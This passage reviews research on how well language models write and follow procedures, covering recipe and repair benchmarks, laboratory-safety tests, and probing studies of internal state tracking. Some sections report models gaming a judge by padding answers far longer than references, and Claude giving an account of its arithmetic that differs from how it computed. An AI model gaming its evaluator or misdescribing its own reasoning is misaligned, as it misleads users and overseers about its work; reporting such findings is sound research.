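Another possible explanation is that the models had memorised the web pages the test came from. To check, the researchers trained two Olmo 3 models further on text that included the source pages of some procedures up to ten times. They then measured how well each model predicted those pages by calculating its perplexity, which is the constant e raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which would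 mean that the model predicted every token with certainty.

| Times the model saw each page | Perplexity, 7B model | Score, 7B model | Perplexity, 32B model | Score, 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 6.0 | 39.3 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 15.8 | 3.5 | 39.4 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 15.7 | 1.4 | 38.1 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 16.5 | 1.2 | 37.9 |

After ten exposures, the smaller model could predict the pages almost word for word, but its score had risen only from 14.0 to 16.5. Most of the benefit in both models came from the first exposure. Memorising a page evidently does little to help a model write a valid procedure when asked in different words. This counts against the idea that chatbots mainly repeat instructions they have read. It also limits Sutskever's argument that better prediction brings a better model of the world, because memorisation can greatly improve prediction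 while barely improving that model.

Chang and colleagues trained three small models by reinforcement learning, where the main reward was the verdict of the judge, which accepts any procedure without a critical failure. The models' scores rose by 10 to 13 points, with one going from 30.3 to 43.5. Training post-trained models to imitate the reference procedures, which rewards one particular wording, lowered their scores by 1 to 8 points.

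Reinforcement learning seems to have drawn on knowledge the models already had. When the researchers applied the same post-training to earlier versions of Olmo 3 7B, reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to a version from 10% of the way through its first training stage and 20.3 points to the final one. Some of what the models learned also applied across topics. Training Qwen3 8B only on food procedures raised its score on crime and law by almost nine points. The model can't have learned property law from recipes, but it may have learned to include essential details it would otherwise have skipped. If so, the original models sometimes failed because they didn't use what they knew.

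The models may instead have learned to write what the judge scores highly. The gains shrank but did not disappear with other judges, at 9 to 11 points with GPT 5 and 7 to 9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Length was a serious problem until the researchers added a reward for staying close to the reference length. Without it, Qwen3 8B scored 67.0, almost level with GPT 5, by writing procedures 53% longer than the references. Some of the extra words may have supplied missing temperatures and times, but the score can't separate those from padding.

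### Writing a plan and putting its steps in order

Rahmani and colleagues designed StepBench to show which parts of a procedure are hard for models. They took 6,885 procedures from wikiHow and used each for several tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, or of text that the judge passed, for three of the 12 models.

| Task | GPT-5.6-sol | Gemini 3 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
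| Choose the missing last step from four options | 75.7 | 78.8 | 21.6 |
| Choose a step missing from anywhere, from four options | 73.6 | 78.2 | 26.3 |
| Find the step that came from another procedure | 66.5 | 71.1 | 48.0 |
| Restore the order of shuffled steps | 63.0 | 58.7 | 16.0 |
| Write the next step | 79.7 | 77.0 | 50.4 |
| Write the whole procedure | 92.1 | 84.5 | 53.6 |

The judge passed 92.1% of the procedures that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol wrote, but the model put shuffled steps back in the reference order only 63.0% of the time, and only 33.1% of the time when there were nine or more steps. Someone who knows why each step in a recipe is there should be able to put the steps in order, so the gap looks like evidence that the model can write a procedure without understanding how its steps depend on each other.

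The two scores use different standards, however, because the judge accepts a whole procedure in any order that works, while the ordering task accepts only the reference order. One procedure that Chang and colleagues collected is for a Bolivian pork stew. Its first five steps, from heating the oil to simmering the meat, must be done in order. The cook then boils potatoes in one pan and corn in another, thickens the stew with breadcrumbs and serves everything together. But the potatoes and corn could go on the stove at any point before the breadcrumbs go in, which makes 42 workable orders. A cook who understood the recipe perfectly and picked one of these orders at random would have a 1 in 42 chance of matching the reference.

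The model's low score on long procedures is still far better than guessing. Nine steps can go in 362,880 orders, so matching the reference a third of the time requires considerable knowledge of which steps come before others. Many of the wrong answers were close to the reference. Some of the references may also be wrong, because a language model removed steps it classified as unnecessary and sometimes changed the order. When people checked 200 of the edited references, a majority judged 81.5% of them correct.

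A fairer measure would count only the orderings that matter, such as frying the pork before adding the water. Without such a measure, the gap between 92.1% and 63.0% is weak evidence that models write without understanding. Across the 14 versions and settings tested, models that ordered steps well also tended to write valid procedures, with a rank correlation of 0.96. This suggests the two abilities have something in common, although larger models may simply be better at both.

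The task of finding a wrong step avoids the problem of order. The researchers replaced one step with a similar one from another procedure in the same category, and GPT-5.6-sol missed it a third of the time. This result is more worrying, because a chatbot that can't spot a step that doesn't belong in someone else's instructions may not spot one in its own. But the replacement step could sometimes be harmless, and there are no human scores for comparison. The researchers also ran GPT-5.6-sol without its reasoning mode, so it could not work through the steps before answering.

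Llama 3.1 8B chose missing steps no better than random guessing among four options, yet the judge passed more than half of its procedures. This looks like the clearest case of writing without understanding, though formatting errors may explain the low score. The tasks required answers in a strict computer-readable format, and any answer the scoring program could not read counted as wrong. Even Gemini 3 Flash had 440 answers marked wrong for this reason on the ordering task in one of its two runs.

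### Procedures published in 2026

Models may do well on wikiHow procedures partly because those procedures were in their training data. Rahmani and colleagues therefore collected 214 procedures from articles created in 2026, after the release or training cutoff of 11 of the 12 models. They adjusted the comparison so that both sets had the same mix of topics and lengths.

The percentage of whole procedures that were valid fell by 16.2 points on average, and by 15.7 points for GPT-5.6-sol. Scores fell by 8.3 points for ordering steps and 7.5 points for writing the next step, but average scores for choosing missing steps and finding wrong ones fell by 1.4 points or less.

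The researchers caution against reading the fall as a measure of memorisation, because the new set is small and they built it slightly differently. Its goals are also shorter, averaging 7.1 words against 10.6. A shorter goal may specify less of the task, so a model could write a good procedure for a different version of it and fail when the judge compares that procedure with the reference. That would help explain why scores for choosing missing steps and finding wrong ones hardly changed, but not why scores for ordering steps fell. But when the researchers matched the sets by goal length instead of procedure length, the fall grew to 19.7 points, although this check is weak because the older set has few short goals. They also could not establish when OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6-sol.

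The experiment with repeated pages suggests that memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole fall, since even ten exposures to the source pages never raised an Olmo model's score by more than about six points. That experiment used different models and a different test, so it can't rule out memorisation as the full explanation. Whatever the cause, 92.1% is probably too high for new or briefly worded requests.

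### Comparing the two scores

GPT 5's score of 68% on How2Everything and GPT-5.6-sol's score of 92% on StepBench do not show that OpenAI's models eliminated three-quarters of their serious errors, because the same model can score much higher on StepBench. Of two older models tested on both, Qwen3 8B scored 35% on How2Everything and 55% on StepBench, and Qwen3 32B scored 46% and 74%. These differences of 20 and 28 points are about as large as the difference between the two OpenAI models.

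| | How2Everything | StepBench |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Tutorials from across the web | wikiHow articles, mostly written with experts |
| Length of procedures | 5 to 15 steps | Half have four steps or fewer |
| What the model gets | Goal, materials and number of steps | Goal only |
| Length of answer | Fixed number of short sentences | Model decides |
| Judge's agreement with people | 80.5% | 82.5% |

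The procedures in StepBench are shorter, which leaves fewer chances for error. StepBench also does not limit the length of the model's answers, which helps the model include necessary details and may make a favorable verdict more likely. Both teams trained a version of Qwen3 8B to imitate GPT 5's verdicts, but on different examples, so the two judges may not be equally strict.

The 92.1% is also surprisingly high. When Rahmani and colleagues compared their judge with people, it passed 84.8% of the plans that people considered valid. At that rate, a model that never made a critical error would have scored only about 85%. The comparison used just 200 plans, and GPT-5.6-sol's plans may be easier for the judge to assess than those of other models. People checked only this sample, not GPT-5.6-sol's full results, so the judge may also be too lenient with its plans.

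### Repairs and laboratory hazards

Questions from people with a broken device are harder than most wikiHow tasks because the cause is often unclear and the person may already have tried a fix that made the problem worse. For *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) collected 991 Reddit questions about phones, computers and lost data. Repair specialists with more than ten years' experience wrote the reference answers, and other specialists checked them. Six models answered each question in one paragraph, and a seventh, GPT-5.4 mini, scored the answers.

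The scores for the 31 English questions about phone batteries show the general pattern. Correctness and completeness are out of five.

| Model | Correctness | Completeness | Answers judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 77% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 52% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 6% |
| Claude 4.6 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 26% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.5 | 2.7 | 68% |

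The judge had the specialist's answer when it scored correctness but not when it scored completeness. Most models scored much higher on completeness than on correctness. An answer can therefore seem complete until someone compares it with an expert's. This resembles the difference between plausible and valid instructions. However, the two scores also measure different things, since an answer can thoroughly address the wrong fault.

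Llama 4 Maverick gave the least complete answers but the second-highest share of safe ones. Vague advice gives the reader fewer steps to follow, and so fewer that could puncture a battery. A model can therefore raise its safety score by giving less detail, even when that makes its answers less useful.

Fewer than a quarter of the answers from Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 on general phone repairs counted as safe. Rahman and colleagues found that Claude's answers often had too few warnings about batteries, liquid damage and opening the device. Even GPT-5.4 sometimes recommended running repair software on a failing drive before copying the data, which could destroy the files the user wanted to save. It also described repairs that only a technician should attempt, without saying where an amateur should stop.

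The test's design may explain some of this. The researchers asked for one concise paragraph and told the models to work with the information given, which left little room for warnings and discouraged the models from asking about the device. They also favoured posts with many comments and votes, which may describe harder repairs than average. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human scores, and GPT-5.4, which did best, comes from the same company as the judge. The low safety scores are a reason for caution with phone batteries, but they don't measure how often chatbots' repair advice causes harm.

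The researchers also translated the questions into Bangla. On computer repairs, GPT-5.4's completeness hardly changed (4.56 to 4.51), but its correctness fell from 3.37 to 2.85. A loose connector is the same fault in either language, so the drop suggests that the knowledge the model can use depends partly on the language of the question. But the judge also worked in Bangla, where it may have been less accurate.

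Laboratory work is another area where a missing warning can do lasting damage. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 descriptions of laboratory situations. The best score on the text-only multiple-choice questions was 86.55%, but no model scored above 70% at identifying the hazards in a situation. Zhou and colleagues warn of an "illusion of understanding" that could lead scientists to trust models too much. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these figures don't describe current ones. A newer benchmark, *LABSHIELD* (2026), covers systems that have to notice hazards themselves, including hard-to-see ones such as transparent glassware, and plan around them.

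Multiple-choice questions are easier partly because one of the options is the answer. A student who asks a chatbot how to run an experiment doesn't supply a list of possible hazards, so the lower score better reflects the answers the student would get. Similarly, the man who replaced his table salt with bromide didn't know to ask whether it was safe to eat.

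## Whether models track the situation that the steps describe

Error rates do not show why a model goes wrong. If a recipe tells the cook to fold in egg whites that went into the batter two steps earlier, the model may have had no record of what was in each bowl, or it may have had one but lost track of which step it was on. State tracking means keeping a correct record of the situation after each step. Researchers can look for such a record inside a model because they can save every number it computes.

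### Reading a fact, then changing it

As a network processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers for each token. Those numbers might contain information about a crochet pattern's stitch count. To find out, researchers can run the network on thousands of patterns with known counts and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the count from the numbers. They then test the probe on patterns it has not seen. If it does much better than a guess made without the network, the numbers contain information about the count.

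The probe has to be simple because the lists also contain information about the words of the text, so a powerful probe could do the arithmetic itself and output a count that the network never computed. Many researchers therefore use a linear probe, which can only multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results.

Even a simple probe shows only that the model contains the information. As *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) points out, the model may not be using it. To test this, researchers use an intervention, in which they change the model's internal numbers to represent a different fact and see whether its output changes to match. If they change a record of 12 stitches to 14 and the model writes a round for 14, it is using the record.

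A model may not use the information that a probe can read from it. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave CodeLlama, a model with 13 billion weights, short texts about objects in numbered boxes, with steps such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". A probe could detect the jar's removal from the model's internal numbers at both the box's label and the word "jar", and was more accurate at the label. But the model used only the information at "jar". Erasing it there made the model answer as if the jar were still in the box, while erasing it at the label did not change the answers.

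### Beakers

The experiment closest to written instructions is in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021). It used two small language models, BART and T5, with 139 and 220 million weights. Each text listed the contents of seven beakers and then gave steps for draining, pouring and mixing them. The researchers first trained the models on about 3,700 such texts to predict the next step. These texts did not include what the beakers contained afterwards.

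A shorter example with three beakers shows what the probe had to do.

| Beaker | At the start | After "drain 2 from the first beaker" | After "pour the third beaker into the second" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 green | empty | empty |
| Second | 3 red | 3 red | 4 red |
| Third | 1 red | 1 red | empty |

The probe takes the model's activations at the words "the second beaker has 3 red" and should output "4 red", which appears nowhere in the text. This is possible because BART and T5 process the whole text before they write anything, so the activations at early words can reflect later steps. A chatbot processes text in one direction, so a record of the new contents would have to be at a later word.

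The probes gave the exact contents of 75.0% of the beakers for BART and 75.5% for T5. But a rule that nothing ever changes would have got 62.7% right, because that share of the beakers ended as they began. BART's probe was wrong about 13.3% of the unchanged beakers and 44.6% of the changed ones, so out of every 100 beakers, it was right about roughly 54 that had not changed and 21 that had. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) cites later work that also traced most of the reported accuracy to trivial cases. The 21 changed beakers still need explaining, since the rule would get none of them right.

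The probes got all seven beakers right in only 7.6% of cases for BART and 14.3% for T5. This is about what one would expect, since seven independent readings that are each 75% reliable would all be right 13% of the time. When the researchers trained a full BART decoder, which is much more powerful than a linear probe, it recovered the complete state 53.5% of the time. The models may therefore represent the beakers' contents better than the linear probe suggests, or the decoder may have worked out some of the contents itself.

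For the intervention, Li and colleagues wrote pairs of texts that began with the same beakers. One text emptied the first beaker and the other emptied the second. They ran a model on the first text, but replaced the numbers it computed for the second beaker with those from the other text. The combined numbers should have represented both beakers as empty, which neither text described. If the model relied on these numbers, it would stop proposing steps that used either beaker. T5's next step fitted two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% when it ran on the two unaltered texts. BART's figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

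This is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the form-only view, which holds that nothing in a model tracks what the words describe. Most of the ability also came from ordinary text, since T5's probe still scored 74.1% without the extra training on beakers. But the models' record of the situation was wrong for nearly half of the things that changed, which makes it too unreliable for following a recipe. The experiment also does not show whether errors in that record caused the models' own bad steps.

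### The Othello board

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports a much clearer result from a network trained only on the moves of 20 million random games of Othello, with no sentences. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the discs they trap. The network was given the names of the squares but not the board or the rules, and its preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Another network, trained without the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, made illegal moves 0.02% of the time, so memorised games can't explain the result.

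A two-layer probe identified whether each square was empty, black or white with an error rate of about 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The researchers then flipped one disc in the network's internal record of the board and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves in the altered position. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edit worked just as well on positions that can never arise in a real game, reducing the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

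In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

Othello is an unusually favourable case for learning to track the situation, because every legal move depends on the board and the first network had nothing else to learn. By contrast, the stitch count in a crochet pattern affects only a few of the tokens.

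### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot that the researchers' employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. The researchers built a second network that approximates Claude's internal activity using 30 million features. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a particular rhyme. The researchers traced which features led to an answer, then tested the explanation by suppressing or adding those features in Claude itself.

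When Claude was given the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin", partly by working in two steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". Claude also used a shortcut that linked Dallas to Austin more directly. A chatbot needs to combine facts in the same two-step way to warn someone with a milk allergy about a sauce when the recipe lists butter but does not mention milk.

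In the rhyme experiment, Claude completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before Claude began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. It then wrote a line that ended in "starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different line that led up to "habit". In 25 other poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the line with the corresponding word 70% of the time.

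The rhyme experiment shows that writing one token at a time does not prevent a chatbot from planning. The program adds one token on each pass, but the network's activity during that pass can represent a word several tokens away, and later passes can use that information. In Claude's line, the choice of "like" in the middle depended partly on the word "rabbit" at the end.

This evidence only covers plans one line long, though, and the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the rest, either Claude did not plan or their tools missed the plan. Choosing a word seven or eight words ahead is much easier than planning the 12 rounds of a crocheted ball. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from those successes. The examples show that Claude can work in these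 ways, but they don't establish how often it does.

A chatbot's explanation of how it reached an answer may not describe what it did. When researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. It didn't mention the separate estimate of the sum's size described earlier. The researchers attribute the mismatch to Claude having learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, while training directly shaped how it adds. Similarly, if a crocheter asks a chatbot why round 3 has 18 stitches, it may give sound arithmetic that it didn't use to choose the number.

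### Good directions and an impossible map

A model can also give excellent answers while apparently having a poor grasp of the situation. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks to give directions in Manhattan. Each training example had a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as "N NW NE E". The networks were not given the street map, which had 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links. One network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes and another on 91 million random ones.

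The networks did very well by ordinary standards. Nearly all their turns were legal, and on trips it had not seen in training, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn and let it continue from there. The table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid.

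| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The drop to 69% apparently means that the first network failed on nearly every trip that included a detour. The shortest routes in training averaged just under 40 turns, and when the chance of a detour is 1% at each turn, a trip of that length has about a 68% chance of meeting none. Published instructions resemble this network's training data because they mostly show the direct route to a finished object. A cook who tells a chatbot that the sugar is already in the wrong bowl is asking for help after the equivalent of a detour.

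The researchers also drew the street map that each network's routes implied. Even the network trained on random routes, which handled detours best, seemed to have an impossible map, with streets labelled northwest that ran east and others that would have needed flyovers. Random errors in following an accurate map could not explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

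Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside that second network and reached a different conclusion. Their probes could identify almost every intersection from its internal activity. They also activated the network's code for an intersection, gave it a turn, and checked which intersection's code grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of the streets they tested, and the correct one was in the top five for 93.3%. The network also used this map. When they edited its record of the taxi's position to a point beside the destination, its next turn could take the taxi there.

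The network's errors came from losing track of the taxi's position. It stores the codes for thousands of intersections in a space too small to keep them separate. When the taxi is on a long ride and still far from its destination, the signal for its true position weakens, and the code for another intersection can interfere. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not where the taxi is. This happened on 8.5% of rides in a test with trips much longer than most in training. Removing the interference cut the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

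A model can give wrong directions because its map is bad or because it uses a good map badly, and the difference matters to anyone trying to explain bad instructions. Vafa and colleagues inferred the map from the routes, but routes can't show which fault is present. The good map in this network does not mean that the other network, which could fail after a single detour, also had one.

### Orbits without gravity

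In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts planets' positions has learned the law that governs their motion. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting suns and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict each position from the ones before it. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions.

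Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun, where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers trained the network a little further to predict forces. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then had it predict forces for five random samples of other solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted each set of predictions. The program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which ignores both the distance and the other mass. Using predictions from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found the correct law every time.

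The network had therefore learned to continue orbits without learning anything it could readily turn into a law of force. It could still have learned something about orbits, as Johannes Kepler did when he predicted the planets' positions accurately from the shapes of their paths, decades before Newton explained those shapes. But the result counts against the argument that a network which predicts well must have modelled the process behind its data.

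*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure to the network's design. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, and the network began training with no information about which tokens were neighbours. It never fully learned this, so it could not calculate distances reliably. Liu and colleagues gave small networks the raw coordinates and added noise in training to stop small errors from building up. Networks trained to predict the orbit from a long stretch of past positions learned to fit an ellipse, as Kepler had. They developed internal representations of Newton's forces, the deeper explanation, only when the researchers limited them to the most recent positions, which ruled out the simpler method of fitting an ellipse.

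Vafa and colleagues also trained an Othello network further to output the whole board. It often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves the same. Similarly, Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network's codes for two intersections tended to be alike if the same turns were legal at both. Training to predict the next token seems to preserve the differences that affect the next token and blur the others. A model that wrote crochet patterns this way could keep each piece consistent from round to round and still produce pieces that don't fit together. ChatGPT's mushroom had that fault, although nobody has looked inside the model that designed it.

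### Boxes, stories and seating plans

The Othello, taxi and orbit networks were each trained on a single kind of data. Some research on how models track changes also relies on special training. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), models learned to follow a set of objects through a series of rearrangements, using one of two methods. The first combines neighbouring rearrangements into larger ones until only one remains. The second starts by working out whether the overall rearrangement is odd or even, which rules out some of the final positions.

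Tang and colleagues looked for something similar in general language models without special training, including CodeLlama and the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1, and did not find it. Each text listed the contents of seven boxes, gave steps for adding, removing and moving objects, and ended with words such as "Box 1 contains the". If the model had updated its record of the boxes after every step, a probe should have been able to read the contents of all of them at the end. In CodeLlama, probes for each object's location were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes for whether an object was in the box named at the end were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model apparently collects the relevant facts from the whole text at once, after the text names the box.

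The model handles removals crudely. When a step removes the jar from Box 2, the model marks "jar", which makes it less likely to name a jar in any box. This method gives the right answer in the standard test, where no two boxes contain the same kind of object, but the researchers predicted that it would fail in three other situations. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the object wrongly disappeared from the answer.

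| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| A step removes a hat from Box 0, but the only hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and a step removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| A step removes a peach from Box 1, and a later step puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark brought the missing object back in 59 to 74% of the failures in the first two situations, which supports the explanation. The second situation arises in recipes when two bowls hold the same ingredient. If a cook tips the sugar out of one bowl, a model that works this way may lose track of the sugar in the other. The larger model made this mistake about half as often, and it handled the returning peach almost perfectly.

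Both models had to answer immediately. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track changing states, especially when they wrote out their reasoning, while previous-generation models often started well but failed after several steps. Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps because the marks fade over a long text and don't have to last as long when the model works in stages.

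Models do much better on stories than on the box task. Drożdż and Heilbron wrote short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place, then asked 48 people and a range of models where an object ended up. When people had to answer in their own words, their accuracy fell from 87.2% with one object in one place to 65.0% with three objects moving among three places. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion weights, stayed close to 100% even with four objects. Replacing the objects' names with invented words made little difference, so the models were not just guessing where such things usually go. The comparison favours the models, because people had 40 seconds to read each story, while a model can draw on every word of it as it answers. The questions also covered only where an object was, whereas the faulty removals appeared when models were asked what a given box contained.

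Vafa and colleagues, who ran the taxi study, also tested chatbots on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the answer. The researchers then gave it pairs of different clues that left the same seating plans possible, and checked whether it accepted the same further statements after both. It scored 0.21, where a consistent solver would score 1. As with the taxi map, this test used only the model's answers, so it can't show whether GPT-4 had the wrong seating plans internally or had the right ones and used them badly.

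The findings apply to chatbots to very different degrees.

| Subject | Models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Othello, taxi routes | Mainly networks trained only on that task | Internal activity, with edits |
| Orbits | Small networks trained only on that task | Mostly further training and predictions |
| Beakers | Small language models with extra training | Internal activity, with edits |
| Objects in boxes | General language models with up to 70 billion weights | Internal activity, with edits |
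| Rhymes, capitals, addition | A commercial chatbot from 2024 | Internal activity, with edits |
| Stories | Language models with up to 72 billion weights | Answers only |
| Seating puzzles | GPT-4 and other large chatbots | Answers only |

In the tests with beakers, boxes and stories, the model was given every event before it had to work out the result. A chatbot writing a recipe has to keep track of steps while it is still making them up. The taxi network had to do this too, because each turn it chose changed its location. It went wrong mostly on long rides, when it lost track of where it was on a map it had learned.

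## Whether models follow meaning when familiar wording points elsewhere

Most tests can't show whether a model has followed the meaning of a request or reproduced familiar wording. People mostly write sensible things, so the sensible answer is usually also the familiar one. For example, a model that represents foam and one that has learned only how recipes usually go would both write "whisk until stiff" in a meringue recipe.

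A test can show whether a chatbot follows meaning or familiar wording only if the two lead to different answers. Suppose a cook tells a chatbot that in her notebook "salt" means sugar and "sugar" means salt, and asks for a meringue recipe using those meanings. A correct recipe would tell her to whisk the egg whites with a cup of "salt", which almost no published recipe does. If the chatbot writes "salt", the words that usually appear near "meringue" can't explain it. If it writes "sugar", it may have missed the meaning of her instruction, or it may have registered the instruction but still produced the usual wording, so a failure on this kind of test is weaker evidence than a success.

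### Languages that exist only as a description

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) built tests of this kind from invented languages. They described the rules of each language in plain English, gave no examples of correct output, and asked models to write in it. The rules required things that English text almost never contains, such as very rare letter pairs or verbs unrelated to the rest of the sentence. The paper is a preliminary account of part of a larger project.

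The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3, counting Qwen3 as two models because they ran it with and without written reasoning. Llama 3 was a base model, which means it was trained to predict the next token but had no post-training. Each model produced 50 outputs per rule, from instructions worded slightly differently. To check whether the rules could have appeared in the models' training data, the researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers. They found only one of the phrases, in unrelated documents, but they could not search GPT-4o's private training data.

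One set of prompts compared the effect of seeing rare letter pairs with the effect of being told to use them. The control prompt asked only for a story of about 20 sentences. A second prompt listed rare pairs but still asked for an ordinary English story. A third presented the same list as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The table gives the median share of letter pairs in the output that came from the list.

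| Model | Ordinary story, no list | List shown, ordinary story requested | List to be used as a language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.002 | 0.566 |
| OLMo 2 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.707 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0 | 0.021 | 0.629 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 0 | 0.042 | 0.396 |
| Llama 3 (base model) | 0 | 0 | 0.0004 |

For GPT-4o, OLMo and Qwen3 with reasoning, the researchers first removed text that wasn't part of the story, such as repetitions of the prompt. The other two rows use the raw output.

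The test shows that the models responded to what the prompt asked them to do with the list, rather than merely echoing it. When GPT-4o was only shown the list, it echoed two letter pairs in a thousand. When it was told to use the listed pairs, they made up more than half of all the pairs it wrote. The test doesn't show that the stories told in the new language had any meaning, because a string of rare letter pairs doesn't have to mean anything.

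Llama's results did not differ reliably between the two conditions. Its median was 0.0004 with an instruction to use the pairs and zero with the pairs alone, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 23% of the time (p = 0.234). This result matters more than Llama's rank in the table suggests, because Llama is the only one of the five models trained purely on next-token prediction. Perhaps that training does not teach a model to follow meaning when familiar wording points elsewhere. But a base model also has little tendency to follow instructions, so Llama may have treated them as text to continue.

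Another pair of rules required the models to add an irrelevant verb next to each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". A sentence about a baker might say that she whisked and "swimqw" the egg whites. One version of the rule required only that the extra verb be irrelevant. The other also required it to be unrelated in meaning to the main verb and to feel random. Verbs that occur close together in English usually have related meanings, so the stricter version requires less familiar wording. In all five models, including Llama, the paired verbs were less alike under the stricter version. The models also marked fewer verbs correctly under it.

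The hardest rules involved translating between two invented systems. In the first, "-qw" marked the past tense, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the second, "-jx" marked the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future. A model that copied a past-tense ending from the first system into the second would move the event into the future. The easier translation task combined about 15 such rules, and the harder one about 17. The harder task's correct answer was mostly digits and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt.

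On the easier task, every model's output was closer to the answer key than random strings were. A model could achieve this by copying pieces of the prompt, because the correct answer reuses names and endings from it. Copying does not give models this advantage on the harder task. There, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the median similarity to the correct answer was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and zero for OLMo and Llama. Qwen3 with reasoning occasionally matched the answer keys exactly.

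Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the strong version of the parrot thesis is false, since some of these outputs make sense only in light of what the instructions mean. They claim that models can produce such outputs, but not that they do so dependably. They also say they have no evidence of human-like understanding, or even of reasoning, and that a wrong answer can't show whether a model failed to represent a rule or failed to carry it out. The conclusion seems right for models with post-training, because an exact translation under more than a dozen unfamiliar rules is very hard to produce from patterns in which symbols go together. The researchers extend the conclusion to base models as well, but Llama failed the story test and the harder translation, so the evidence for that claim is mainly Llama's results on the pairs of verbs.

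Most models did worse at writing in rare letter pairs than at adding marked verbs, even though the letter pairs involve one main rule and the verbs involve two or three. The verb rules leave the rest of the sentence in ordinary English, while the letter pairs replace it. The researchers suspect that models often have the abstraction they need but can't use it freely without the forms in which they learned it.

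### The pull of a likely answer

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) had earlier measured this effect of familiar wording directly. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks with fixed rules, where the probability of the text should not have affected the answer. One task was decoding a shift cipher, in which each letter stands for the letter a fixed number of places away in the alphabet. A person decoding with a chart follows the same steps whether the message is ordinary or bizarre, but GPT-4's results across the tasks depended heavily on how familiar the task or its answer was.

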